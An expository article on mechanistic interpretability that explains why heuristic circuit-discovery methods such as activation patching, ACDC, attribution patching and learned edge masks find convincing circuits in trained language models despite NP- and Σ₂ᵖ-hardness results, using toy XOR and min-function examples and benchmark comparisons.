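# Why heuristic circuit discovery works in practice despite worst-case hardness results

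## What a circuit is and what it means for finding one to be hard

Circuit discovery is the search for a small set of components in a trained neural network that accounts for one particular thing the network does. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that tries to reverse-engineer networks into parts a person can understand. Most current methods are heuristics, fast procedures with no proof that their answer is correct or the best available. In 2024 and 2025, theorists showed that many exact versions of the search are intractable, meaning (under a standard assumption) that no efficient algorithm solves every case. Yet the heuristics still return circuits that look right. Whether these two facts conflict depends on what "circuit", "right" and "hard" mean.

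### Networks as graphs

A neural network computes its output in stages, and one can draw this computation as a graph. The nodes are components, such as single neurons or, in the language models called transformers, attention heads, which move information from earlier words in a text to later ones. The edges are the routes by which one component's output feeds into another. A circuit is a subgraph, a subset of the components that someone proposes as the cause of a behaviour. The analyst chooses how finely to divide the network, as Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) point out in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. This choice matters a good deal because the number of components determines the size of the search.

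The standard worked example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, on a task they named indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The simple rule for this task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

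Their circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has already appeared. Others steer the last heads in the chain, which Wang and colleagues call name movers, away from that name, so that the name movers copy the remaining name to the output. Because a head can do different work at different words, Wang and colleagues counted (head, word position) pairs, and the circuit contains 1.1% of those in the network. Researchers still use the task as a test case, most recently in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

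### Ablation and faithfulness

To test the claim that 26 heads produce the behaviour, one switches off everything else and checks whether the behaviour survives. Switching a component off is called ablation, and there is more than one way to do it. The crudest is to set the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant offset, and zero may be far from that average.

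They replaced each ablated head's output with its mean over a set of reference sentences. These sentences had the same grammar as the originals but used three unrelated names instead of two, so no name occurred twice. Averaging keeps what the reference sentences share, such as the fact that a name belongs in a given position, and removes the information needed to solve the task. Other researchers instead replace a component's output with its value from a run on a single different input.

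Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone, with the rest of the network ablated, reproduces the full network's behaviour on stated inputs. Wang and colleagues measured it with the logit difference, which is the raw score (logit) the model gives the right name as the next word minus the score it gives the wrong one. The full network averages 3.56. The 26-head circuit falls short by 0.46, so it recovers 87% of the logit difference.

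That 87% depends on the sentences, the ablation method and the measure, and changing any of them can change the number for the same circuit. An automatic search also needs a threshold for how large a shortfall is acceptable. Adding the threshold gives a faithfulness test, a rule that accepts or rejects any proposed circuit. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes, based on earlier experiments, that the circuit a search returns can be highly sensitive to both the measure and the threshold.

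### Four grades of minimality

The whole network is always faithful to itself, so a faithful circuit is informative only if it is also small. Researchers describe small circuits as "minimal", but they use the word for several different properties. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four of them on a toy network small enough to check by hand.

The network takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. It has six nodes:

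- v1 = x2
- v2 = x1
- v3 = x1
- v4 = x1 XOR x2
- v5 = x1 XOR x2
- v6 = 0

XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when its two arguments differ and 0 when they agree, so anything XORed with itself is 0. The network's output is the XOR of all six nodes. v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and v6 contributes nothing, so the output is v1, which equals x2. Ablating a node here means dropping it from the XOR. The faithfulness test is the strictest possible, since a circuit passes only if its output equals x2 for all four possible inputs.

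Six nodes have 64 subsets, and 16 of them pass. The table sorts those 16 by grade, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Grade | Requirement beyond being faithful | Example | Circuits that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one known component breaks faithfulness | {v1, v6} | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks faithfulness | {v1, v2, v3} | 8 |
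| Subset-minimal | No smaller faithful circuit lies inside it | {v2, v4} | 5 |
| Smallest | No faithful circuit in the network has fewer components | {v1} | 1 |

Take {v1, v6}. Removing v1 leaves a circuit that always outputs 0, so v1 is a breaking point and the circuit is quasi-minimal. Yet v6 does nothing at all, and the definition tolerates it. It would tolerate any number of such passengers: the full six-node network is quasi-minimal too. (Hadad and colleagues give {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} as their example of this grade, but removing any one of those five nodes breaks the output, so it meets the stricter local condition as well.)

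The circuit {v1, v2, v3} has no idle node in that sense, because removing v1 makes the output 0 and removing only v2 or only v3 makes it x1 XOR x2. However, v2 and v3 are needed only to cancel each other, so removing both leaves v1, which is faithful alone. Testing components one at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that all three are essential.

The pair {v2, v4} computes x1 XOR x1 XOR x2, which is x2, and neither node does so alone. A search that reaches this circuit therefore cannot shrink it by deleting nodes, even though {v1} is a circuit half the size. The two circuits share no nodes, so one has to look outside {v2, v4} to learn that it is not the smallest.

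Real components also interact, though less neatly. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers they had identified at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, far less than they expected, because other heads that had not been doing this job began copying the name to the output. One-at-a-time tests can therefore also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a component that normally performs the task look dispensable.

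### Easy, hard and harder

With six nodes, one can list all 64 subsets and pick the smallest faithful one. Each extra component doubles the number of subsets. With 100 components there are 2^100, about 1.27 × 10^30, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the number of components grows further if heads are split by word position or neurons are included. Wang and colleagues had the same problem on a much smaller scale. One of their checks called for testing every subset of the 26 heads in the circuit they had already found. That would have meant scoring about 67 million subsets over many sentences each, so they tested a sample instead.

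A problem can have too many possible answers to check one by one and still be easy, because there may be a cleverer method. A long list can be ordered in an astronomical number of ways, but computers sort it quickly. Complexity theory studies when cleverer methods exist, by looking at how an algorithm's running time grows with the size of the input. If the time grows like a fixed power of the size, such as the square or the cube, theorists call the algorithm efficient. P is the class of problems that have an efficient algorithm.

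NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, even if finding one takes a long time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a painstaking search to assemble without a picture but only a glance to check. Every problem in P is also in NP, but whether every problem in NP is also in P is an open question. The conjecture that some are not, written P ≠ NP, is often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*. Nearly all hardness results, including those about circuits, assume this conjecture or a stronger one.

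A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, one usually shows how to quickly translate each case of a known NP-hard problem into a case of the new one. Any fast method for the new problem would then give a fast method for the old one.

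For example, one circuit discovery problem is to decide whether a network has a circuit of at most a given size, say 20 neurons, that gives the same output as the full network on a given input. Checking a proposed circuit takes one run and a comparison of outputs, so the problem is in NP. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that it is NP-complete for multi-layer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network.

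A proposed circuit is harder to check if it must match the network on every possible input. A single mismatch rules it out, and a network with 100 yes-or-no inputs has 2^100 combinations to go through. Finding such a circuit means answering a question of the form "is there a circuit such that, for all inputs, ...", which nests one search inside another. Problems of this form make up a class called Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. Even a device that instantly answered any NP question would only make each candidate easy to check, and one would still have to search for the right circuit. Adolfi and colleagues placed the all-inputs version among the hardest problems in that class. The toy network's faithfulness test also covers all inputs, but it is easy to run only because there are four of them.

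### Worst case, approximation and average case

In complexity theory, an instance is one concrete input to a problem. For circuit discovery, that means a particular network together with a behaviour to explain. NP-hardness is a worst-case property. It implies that no efficient algorithm gets every instance right if P ≠ NP, but it does not imply that any particular instance is hard. GPT-2 small is a single finite network, so for any given task some program could print its smallest circuit almost instantly, although we would need to know the circuit to write that program.

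Adolfi and colleagues examined five ways to settle for less than an algorithm that is always fast and exactly right. The algorithm might return a circuit that exceeds the smallest by at most a fixed number of neurons, or by at most a factor that shrinks with more computing time. It might instead be fast and correct on all but a small number of instances, fast and correct with high probability on each instance, or always correct and fast with high probability. For many of their circuit problems, they rule out all five. These results are stronger than plain hardness, but they still concern the set of all possible networks.

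Average-case analysis measures how hard a problem is on instances drawn from a stated probability distribution. The subject goes back to Leonid Levin, who observed in the 1980s that an NP-hard problem can be easy on most inputs, or on most of those that matter in practice. *Frequency of Correctness versus Average-Case Polynomial Time and Generalized Juntas* (2008) sets out the formal version, which pairs a problem with a distribution. Changing the distribution can make a hard problem easy.

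At present, one cannot argue from the worst case to the average case. According to *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008), whether P ≠ NP implies that NP contains any problem that is hard on average is a major open question. So the circuit theorems could all be true, P could differ from NP, and finding circuits in the networks people use could still be easy.

Typical instances could also be hard. Worst-case analysis needs no distribution over instances, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*, it is often the more reliable guide to difficulty unless one can make fairly specific assumptions. Adolfi and colleagues defend using it on similar grounds, since so little is known about which instances interpretability research will have to solve. For circuits, the relevant distribution is over the networks that gradient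 descent produces from a particular architecture and body of data, and there is no convenient formula for those networks.

A worst-case hardness theorem covers every possible network, including those whose weights a theorist has set by hand so that finding the circuit amounts to solving some other hard problem. Practitioners work only with trained networks, which are a tiny and unusual fraction of these. An algorithm could therefore fail on most possible networks and still succeed on all the trained ones.

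### The puzzle

If P ≠ NP, no efficient method can find the smallest faithful circuit in every network, and several kinds of approximation are also intractable. Yet fast methods with no guarantees keep producing circuits that researchers find convincing. Adolfi and colleagues hold that the theorems do apply in practice, and that the heuristics succeed at an easier problem, finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can resemble the circuits people want. Another view is that trained networks are not worst-case instances. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center expects this to be true for a related problem, estimating a network's average behaviour. Hadad and colleagues prefer to change the question to one that an algorithm can answer with a guarantee.

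## How the heuristic searches work

Every method in this section builds on activation patching, an experiment in which researchers replace part of a network's computation and record how the output changes. Running it directly takes one forward pass (one computation of the output from an input) for each part tested. Most work since 2023 has gone into estimating the results without running every test.

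### Activation patching

The procedure needs two prompts that differ in one respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The procedure runs the network on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations. It then runs the network on the Colosseum prompt, replacing one component's activation with the saved value. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. The procedure repeats the second run for every other component. Patching a component that only detects that the text is in English has no effect, because both prompts are in English, so the choice of the second prompt partly determines what the search can find.

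Researchers call the prompt whose behaviour they want to explain the clean input and the other one the corrupted input. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run is "noising", and it shows whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run is "denoising", and it shows whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour. If M is a measure such as the logit difference, the noising effect of a component c is

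M(clean run) − M(clean run with c set to its corrupted value).

Path patching applies the same idea to a connection between two components. In a transformer, each component adds its output to a running total that later components read, so a component's input is a sum with one term for each earlier component. One can therefore corrupt one term in one component's input while leaving every other component's copy of that term unchanged. This can distinguish cases that look identical when one patches whole components, such as whether component A affects the output only through B, or directly while B amplifies the signal. Wang and colleagues used path patching to find their indirect object circuit, and according to a review, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised it to any number of paths.

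The number of edges grows much faster than the number of components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks (layers of ordinary neurons that alternate with the attention layers), but *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges, because each component reads from all earlier ones and each head has three separate inputs. Testing every edge on 200 prompts takes about 6.5 million forward passes, which is a lot of computation but far less than testing all 2^32,491 subsets of the edges would take.

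### A network with a backup

The saving comes from ignoring how components interact. Suppose a network computes

y = min(1, a + b),

where a and b are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The clean output is min(1, 2) = 1 and the corrupted output is 0. Patching a alone gives min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so it has no effect, and the same is true for b. Patching both brings the output down to 0. One-at-a-time noising would therefore conclude that neither component matters, although together they produce the whole output.

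Denoising gives the opposite answer. Starting from the corrupted input, restoring either a or b brings the output back to 1, so each gets an effect of 1 and the two effects sum to twice the total change. The discrepancy is an interaction term of −1, which noising includes in each component's score (1 − 1 = 0) and denoising leaves out. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) derive the general version of this result in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. The effect patching assigns to a component also depends on the states of other components, and in the indirect object circuit this hides the effects of some components and inflates those of others.

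Heimersheim and Nanda call this structure an OR gate, since either input is enough. They recommend denoising for OR gates. For AND gates, where the output needs both inputs and restoring only one has no effect, they recommend noising. Researchers do not know in advance which kind a network contains, and it may contain both. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports AND gates, OR gates and additive combinations in the indirect object circuit.

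One-at-a-time patching finds a smallest faithful circuit if no component has a negative effect and patching any set of components lowers M by exactly the sum of their individual effects. The search sorts the components by effect and removes them, smallest first, for as long as the total loss stays within the allowed limit. This works because removing any r components lowers M by at least as much as removing the r with the smallest effects. A problem that is NP-hard in general then takes one patch per component and a sort. Negative effects complicate this, since removing a helpful component and a harmful one can leave the output unchanged. Finding effects that cancel exactly is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete but becomes easy if the numbers are rounded coarsely.

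Real backups are usually weaker than the one in the example. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups make up for about 70% of the original component's contribution. Patching that component would then still show about 30% of its contribution, which is often enough to notice.

### ACDC: deleting edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search that researchers had been doing by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the whole graph G as its current circuit H and works from the output back to the input:

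1. Take the next component, starting from the output, and go through the edges that lead into it.
2. For each edge, temporarily replace the activation it carries with the corrupted one and run the network.
3. Compute how far the circuit's predictions now lie from the full network's. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical.
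4. If KL(G‖H without the edge) − KL(G‖H) is less than a threshold τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise put it back.

ACDC differs from plain patching because each test takes the earlier deletions into account. For y = min(1, a + b), with the change in y used in place of the KL divergence, ACDC might test a first, find no change and delete it. It then keeps b, which now carries the whole output. If it tests b first, it keeps a. Either way it returns a faithful circuit of the smallest possible size, but the circuit does not show that the network has a second route to the answer. Conmy and colleagues found one case in their experiments where the order of testing changed the results.

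Cancellation causes a different problem by making greedy deletion stop too early. On the six-node XOR network from the previous section, greedy deletion removes only v6 and stops with five nodes, although v1 alone is enough. ACDC finds a smallest circuit only if the edges that look necessary while most of the network is present are still necessary after the rest is removed.

The threshold applies to each deletion separately, so a thousand deletions that each raise the divergence by just under τ can raise it by almost 1,000τ in total. Users also have to check the final circuit's faithfulness, and they usually try several thresholds.

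ACDC needs at most one forward pass per edge for each prompt, but this still scales poorly to large models. CodeLlama-13B, a language model for code with 13 billion parameters, has about 3.9 million edges.

### Attribution patching: estimating every patch at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the individual tests with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), gives each edge the score

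(z′ − z) · ∂M/∂z,

where z is the activation on the clean input, z′ is the activation on the corrupted input, and ∂M/∂z is the gradient, the rate at which M changes as z changes. This is the first-order Taylor approximation of a patch: take the slope at the clean point and assume it stays the same all the way to the corrupted point.

A backward pass, the computation that networks use in training, produces the gradients for all edges together. EAP therefore needs two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, however many edges there are. It then keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores. (Syed and colleagues say that ACDC's cost grows exponentially with the number of nodes, but ACDC tests each edge at most once, so its cost is proportional to the number of edges.)

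On y = min(1, a + b), EAP misses both components. At the clean point a + b is 2, above the cap of 1, so a small change in either input doesn't change y, and both gradients and scores are zero. The same problem rules out KL divergence from the full network's output as the measure. At the clean point that divergence is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is zero and every edge would score zero. Syed and colleagues instead used task-specific measures such as the logit difference.

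They also checked the estimates against real patches on a small model that completes Python documentation. The correlation was fairly weak (R² = 0.27). For the outliers they examined, moving an activation from its clean to its corrupted value changed the measure quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope overstated the full effect. In the min example, EAP estimates each single patch correctly, since patching a or b alone has no effect, but it misses the effect of patching both. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two kinds of failure that make attribution patching miss important components, and proposed corrections for both.

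EAP is accurate if the measure changes roughly linearly as each activation moves from clean to corrupted, and if the effects of different edges add up. The first condition makes the gradient a good predictor of a patch's effect, and the second makes individual patches a good guide to circuits. EAP can still find good circuits when its estimates of individual patches are poor. It matched the hand-made circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, even though its estimates correlated only weakly with the actual patch effects. Syed and colleagues nevertheless recommended using EAP to remove most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

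### Averaging the gradient or cleaning it up

Hanna and colleagues dealt with flat gradients by measuring the slope at several points. Their method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), blends the clean input x with the corrupted input x′ in m steps and scores each edge by

(z′ − z) · (average over k = 1, …, m of the gradient at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)).

In the min example, a and b rise together from 0 to 1. The slope is 1 until their sum reaches the cap, halfway along, and 0 after that. The average slope is therefore 1/2, and each component gets a score of 1/2 in size. The two scores add up to 1, the whole change in the output. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, which is slightly less accurate here. The blends set a and b to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the slope is 1 at only the first two, so each component scores 0.4.

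These numbers do not estimate the effects of the individual patches, which are zero. Blending the inputs changes all the components together, while a patch changes one and leaves the rest clean. Here the difference helps, because integrated gradients divide the joint effect between the two components responsible for it. But the scores do not show whether a and b are alternatives or whether the network needs both. A circuit that keeps every high-scoring component would include both, though one is enough.

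EAP-IG takes about m times as long as EAP, so its running time still doesn't depend on the number of edges. It also works with KL divergence, because the gradient is no longer zero at the blended inputs. Another version blends each component's activations instead of the input, but its running time also grows with the network's depth, and Hanna and colleagues found that it performed about the same. They also chose edges with a greedy search over the scores, which gave more faithful circuits than taking the top-scoring edges. They then removed any component left without an incoming or outgoing connection.

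Relevance patching (RelP) still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in the EAP formula with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. The backward pass treats some quantities as constants, including the attention weights, the scale factor in each normalisation layer and the nonlinear part of each neuron's activation function. These are sources of noisy or misleading gradients.

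Their rules do not cover the min function, but the same approach works on it. At the clean point, min(1, 2) equals 2 × 1/2. Holding the factor of 1/2 constant makes the slope 1/2, so each component again scores 1/2, but from a single backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared each method's scores with the results of real patches on 100 pairs of indirect object prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gap was smaller for some other parts of the networks. RelP still scores components one at a time, so the interactions that affect patching also affect RelP, however accurately it estimates a patch.

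### Learning which components to keep

The other main approach treats the circuit as something to train. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, freeze the network's weights and attach to each edge a mask value z between 0 and 1. The edge then carries

z · (its activation in the current run) + (1 − z) · (its corrupted activation).

Each edge has a mask z, which leaves the edge intact at 1 and fully patches it at 0. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to minimise the KL divergence from the full network plus a penalty that pushes the proportion of removed edges towards a target. Random noise in the masks pushes them towards exactly 0 or 1, and any that are still fractional at the end are rounded using a cut-off such as 0.5. Bhaskar and colleagues also had to add a mask for each component, because training with edge masks alone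 had difficulty removing enough edges.

With masks z₁ and z₂ on a and b, the min example becomes y = min(1, z₁ + z₂). Keeping one edge gives the full output with a smaller sparsity penalty than keeping both, so training will tend to remove one of them. Since a and b are symmetric in this example, which one is removed depends on the starting values and the noise.

Bhaskar and colleagues timed the three methods on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They used one H100 GPU and had each method remove about 96.6% of the edges.

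| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 11.3 hours | not run |
| EAP | 21 seconds | 43 seconds | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 49 minutes | 51 minutes |

Edge Pruning's running time barely changes because it uses a fixed number of training steps, but it needs a lot of memory. Every component has its own mixture of clean and corrupted inputs, so the network must keep all earlier outputs separate instead of adding them into one running total. Edge Pruning took 32 GPUs for CodeLlama-13B.

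Learned masks do not require additive effects, since each training step runs the network with many edges partly or wholly removed. They do rely on gradient descent finding a good solution among many poor ones, and on the network's behavior with partly removed edges being a reasonable guide to its behavior with edges fully on or off. They can also be unstable and need careful tuning, and a run for one circuit size gives little information about other sizes.

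*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) addresses the last two problems. Its method, MAttr, learns one score per component. Each training step picks a random budget k, converts the scores into soft masks that add up to k, and adjusts the scores to preserve the network's behaviour under that budget. There is no separate penalty for size. The learned scores rank the components, so one can read off a circuit of any size, with each smaller circuit nested inside the larger ones. The paper also proves that, on average, a single step of plain gradient descent from equal scores gives a form of integrated gradients. Later steps can correct the ranking, which a method that computes its scores only once cannot do.

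*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) accounts for interactions directly by patching components in sets. Suppose the min example also has two idle components, c and d. Among the six possible pairs, only {a, b} has an effect when patched. The average effect of the pairs that include a is 1/3 and the average of those that do not is 0, so a scores 1/3, as does b. The idle components score −1/3 rather than zero, but the ranking is still correct. Testing every set is impossible in a real network, so the paper's method, JuntaLearner, learns which sets to test. It samples sets, patches each one and raises the probability of sampling the components in sets with large effects, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones.

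JuntaLearner can also hold some later components at their clean values, which stops backups from taking over. In GPT-2 small, this raises the measured effect of the main name movers from 0.14 under ordinary patching to 1.16, and lowers that of the backup name movers from 0.74 to 0.60. However, holding all the eligible later components fixed lowered JuntaLearner's scores on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. As with Edge Pruning, the compute needed for training does not depend on the number of components. On Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every attention head. On smaller models, it was slower than exact patching.

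### What researchers use in 2026

No method has become the standard. EAP-IG, which takes little compute and needs no training, is the closest to a default. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses EAP-IG or RelP to find circuits in models with up to four billion parameters, and papers that introduce new methods usually include EAP-IG or another form of integrated gradients among their baselines.

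Learned masks lead the main public comparison, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) scores a method by the faithfulness of its circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it. Attribution methods and learned masks did best when the benchmark was introduced. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition on the benchmark later that year, reports good results from combining several methods and from filtering out components with unstable effects. By September 2026, MAttr was first with an average score of 5.6, ahead of the runner-up's 1.95. A method whose circuits exactly matched the full network at every size would score 1, so much of this lead comes from circuits that outperform the network they are supposed to explain. The benchmark's second measure penalises this, and JuntaLearner scored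 far better on it than MAttr.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still uses ACDC rather than EAP or EAP-IG, because those two score each edge independently and their top edges may not connect into a working circuit. In the paper's tests on models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits kept far less of the model's accuracy than ACDC circuits of the same size.

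## The case that the hardness theorems bind real work

The argument that the hardness theorems apply in practice rests on proofs by Adolfi and colleagues and on their account of what methods like ACDC, which searches by deleting edges, find instead of the circuits researchers want.

### Writing a graph problem into a network

The theorems concern multi-layer perceptrons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive or 0 otherwise. In the proof below, the output neuron instead gives 1 for a positive total and 0 otherwise.

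The basic problem, from the first section, is to take a network M, one input x and a size limit u, and find a circuit C of at most u neurons with C(x) = M(x). Deleting the neurons outside the circuit is the same as ablating them to zero.

To prove this problem NP-hard, Adolfi and colleagues translated the clique problem into it. That problem starts from a graph of points and lines and asks whether it contains k points with a line between every two of them. It is a classic NP-hard problem. The translation turns the graph into a network with four layers:

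1. One input neuron, which receives a 1.
2. One neuron for each point, which copies the input neuron.
3. One neuron for each line, which adds up the neurons for the two points at its ends and has a bias of −1. It outputs 1 only if both are present.
4. One output neuron, which adds up the line neurons and has a bias of −(k(k−1)/2 − 1). It outputs 1 only if at least k(k−1)/2 line neurons are on, which is the number of lines among k points that all connect to each other.

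The size limit is k(k−1)/2 + k + 2, just enough for those lines, their k points, the input neuron and the output neuron.

Suppose k = 3, so the question is whether the graph contains a triangle. Let the points be A, B, C and D and the lines AB, BC, CA and CD. The network has ten neurons. All four line neurons are on, so the output neuron's total is 4 − 2 = 2 and the network outputs 1. A circuit may keep at most 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 neurons. The triangle's three points and three lines, plus the input and output neurons, make a circuit of exactly eight. Its output neuron's total is 3 − 2 = 1, so it also outputs 1.

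Replacing the line CA with DA makes the graph a square. The network still has ten neurons and outputs 1, and a faithful circuit still needs three line neurons. But any three sides of a square touch all four corners, so the smallest faithful circuit has 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 neurons. A faithful eight-neuron circuit exists only if the graph has a triangle.

The same construction works for any graph and any k, and writing down the network takes little time, so a fast method for finding circuits would also find cliques quickly. The input is always a single 1, so all the difficulty comes from choosing which neurons to keep.

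### Shallow networks and small circuits

Researchers expect the circuits they look for to be small, which might make the search easier. Still, a network of 1,000 neurons contains about 3 × 10^41 sets of 20 neurons to try. A better algorithm's running time would grow explosively only with the size of the circuit. For a 20-neuron circuit, it might take 2^20 steps (about a million) multiplied by the square of the number of neurons in the network. Complexity theorists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if it has an algorithm of this kind. Here the parameter is the circuit's size.

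Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a bounded circuit is not fixed-parameter tractable, under a standard conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. The result holds even if the circuit's size, the network's depth, its numbers of inputs and outputs, and its largest weight and bias all stay small together. This is because the clique network has four layers, one input, one output and no weight above 1, however large the graph, and both its output neuron's bias and the limit on circuit size depend only on k. Limiting depth alone therefore doesn't make the problem tractable. Limiting depth and width together does, but only because it limits the total number of neurons, which makes it feasible to try every subset.

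### How much the approximation results exclude

Adolfi and colleagues also rule out the five kinds of approximation listed earlier for this problem. Two of them relax the circuit's size, and the proof for these uses a translation from vertex cover, the problem of finding the fewest points in a graph that touch every line. The proof excludes an efficient algorithm that can get as close as one likes to the smallest size, but not one that always comes within a factor of two, which would be enough for someone searching for 1% of a network. In the networks built for this proof, the full network is itself less than twice the size of the smallest circuit.

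The vertex cover proof also relies on the convention that a neuron is silent once all its inputs are deleted. Under plain zero ablation, a neuron with a positive bias would keep firing, and much smaller circuits would then reproduce the output of the networks in this proof. The clique proof does not need this convention, because a line neuron with a missing point already outputs 0.

The other three kinds of approximation allow an algorithm to be occasionally wrong or slow. Adolfi and colleagues only sketch the argument against these, and it relies on additional conjectures about complexity classes.

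### All inputs, and patching

For the version of the problem that covers every possible input, Adolfi and colleagues encoded a problem from logic in a network. The logic problem starts with an always-true formula made of terms linked by "or", where each term requires three variables to have particular true-or-false values. The task is to decide whether some k of the terms are enough to keep the formula always true. The network evaluates the formula, using a pair of neurons for each term. Another neuron switches off every term on some inputs unless the circuit keeps all the neurons that carry the variables. The only choice left is which terms to keep, so a small faithful circuit corresponds to a short formula that is always true.

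This makes the all-inputs problem complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class one level above NP, so under standard assumptions it can't be efficiently translated into SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. The one-input problem can be, which matters because SAT solvers work reasonably well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues suggest borrowing their techniques.

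The suggestion to use SAT solvers is in slight tension with the rest of the case. SAT is NP-complete, so the solvers are useful only because the instances people give them tend to be easier than the worst ones. Anyone who expects them to find circuits is assuming that circuit discovery problems also tend to be easier than the worst ones.

Activation patching is a less crude test than deleting neurons, so one might hope that it leads to an easier problem. In the patching version that Adolfi and colleagues formalised, we are given an input y and a set of other inputs, and must find at most k neurons such that copying their activations from the run on y into the runs on the other inputs always gives the output for y.

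This problem is also NP-complete, by a reduction from dominating set, which asks for the fewest points in a graph such that every other point is next to one of them. Each point has a neuron that is 1 in the ordinary run and 0 in the run on y. Each point also has a later neuron that stays on only while the point neurons for it and all its neighbours are 1. To change the output, the patches have to switch off all the later neurons, and the smallest set of point neurons that does so corresponds to the smallest dominating set. The approximation result is stronger here than for sufficient circuits, because it rules out a guarantee within any constant factor of the smallest size.

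Finding a small set of neurons whose removal, or ablation, changes the network's output is also hard. Adolfi and colleagues studied counting circuits as well, because a heuristic is more likely to find a good circuit if good circuits are common. They showed that counting the faithful circuits within a size limit is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. Their theorem is about exact counts, however, and a rough estimate would be enough to judge a heuristic's chances.

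The table gives the main results, using the grades of minimality defined earlier.

| Problem | Known inputs | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful circuit within a size limit | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Subset-minimal circuit within a size limit | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Subset-minimal circuit of any size | Open | Open |
| Quasi-minimal circuit of any size | Efficient algorithm | Open |
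| Small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Small set of neurons whose patching gives the target output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Number of faithful circuits within a size limit | #P-complete | #P-hard |

### What ACDC finds instead

ACDC runs in polynomial time, so Adolfi and colleagues conclude that it is unlikely to solve the problems they proved hard. They then have to explain why researchers who use it often get interesting circuits.

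They answer that ACDC is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Such a circuit can be any size, as long as it has one known neuron, v, whose removal breaks it. They prove that an efficient algorithm can find one for known inputs, using repeated halving to locate v, and that the patching version of the problem also has an efficient algorithm.

A quasi-minimal circuit is easy to mistake for one in which every part is necessary. It reproduces the behaviour, and ablating v breaks that behaviour, but quasi-minimality guarantees only that v is necessary. According to Adolfi and colleagues, this explains three common complaints about heuristic circuits.

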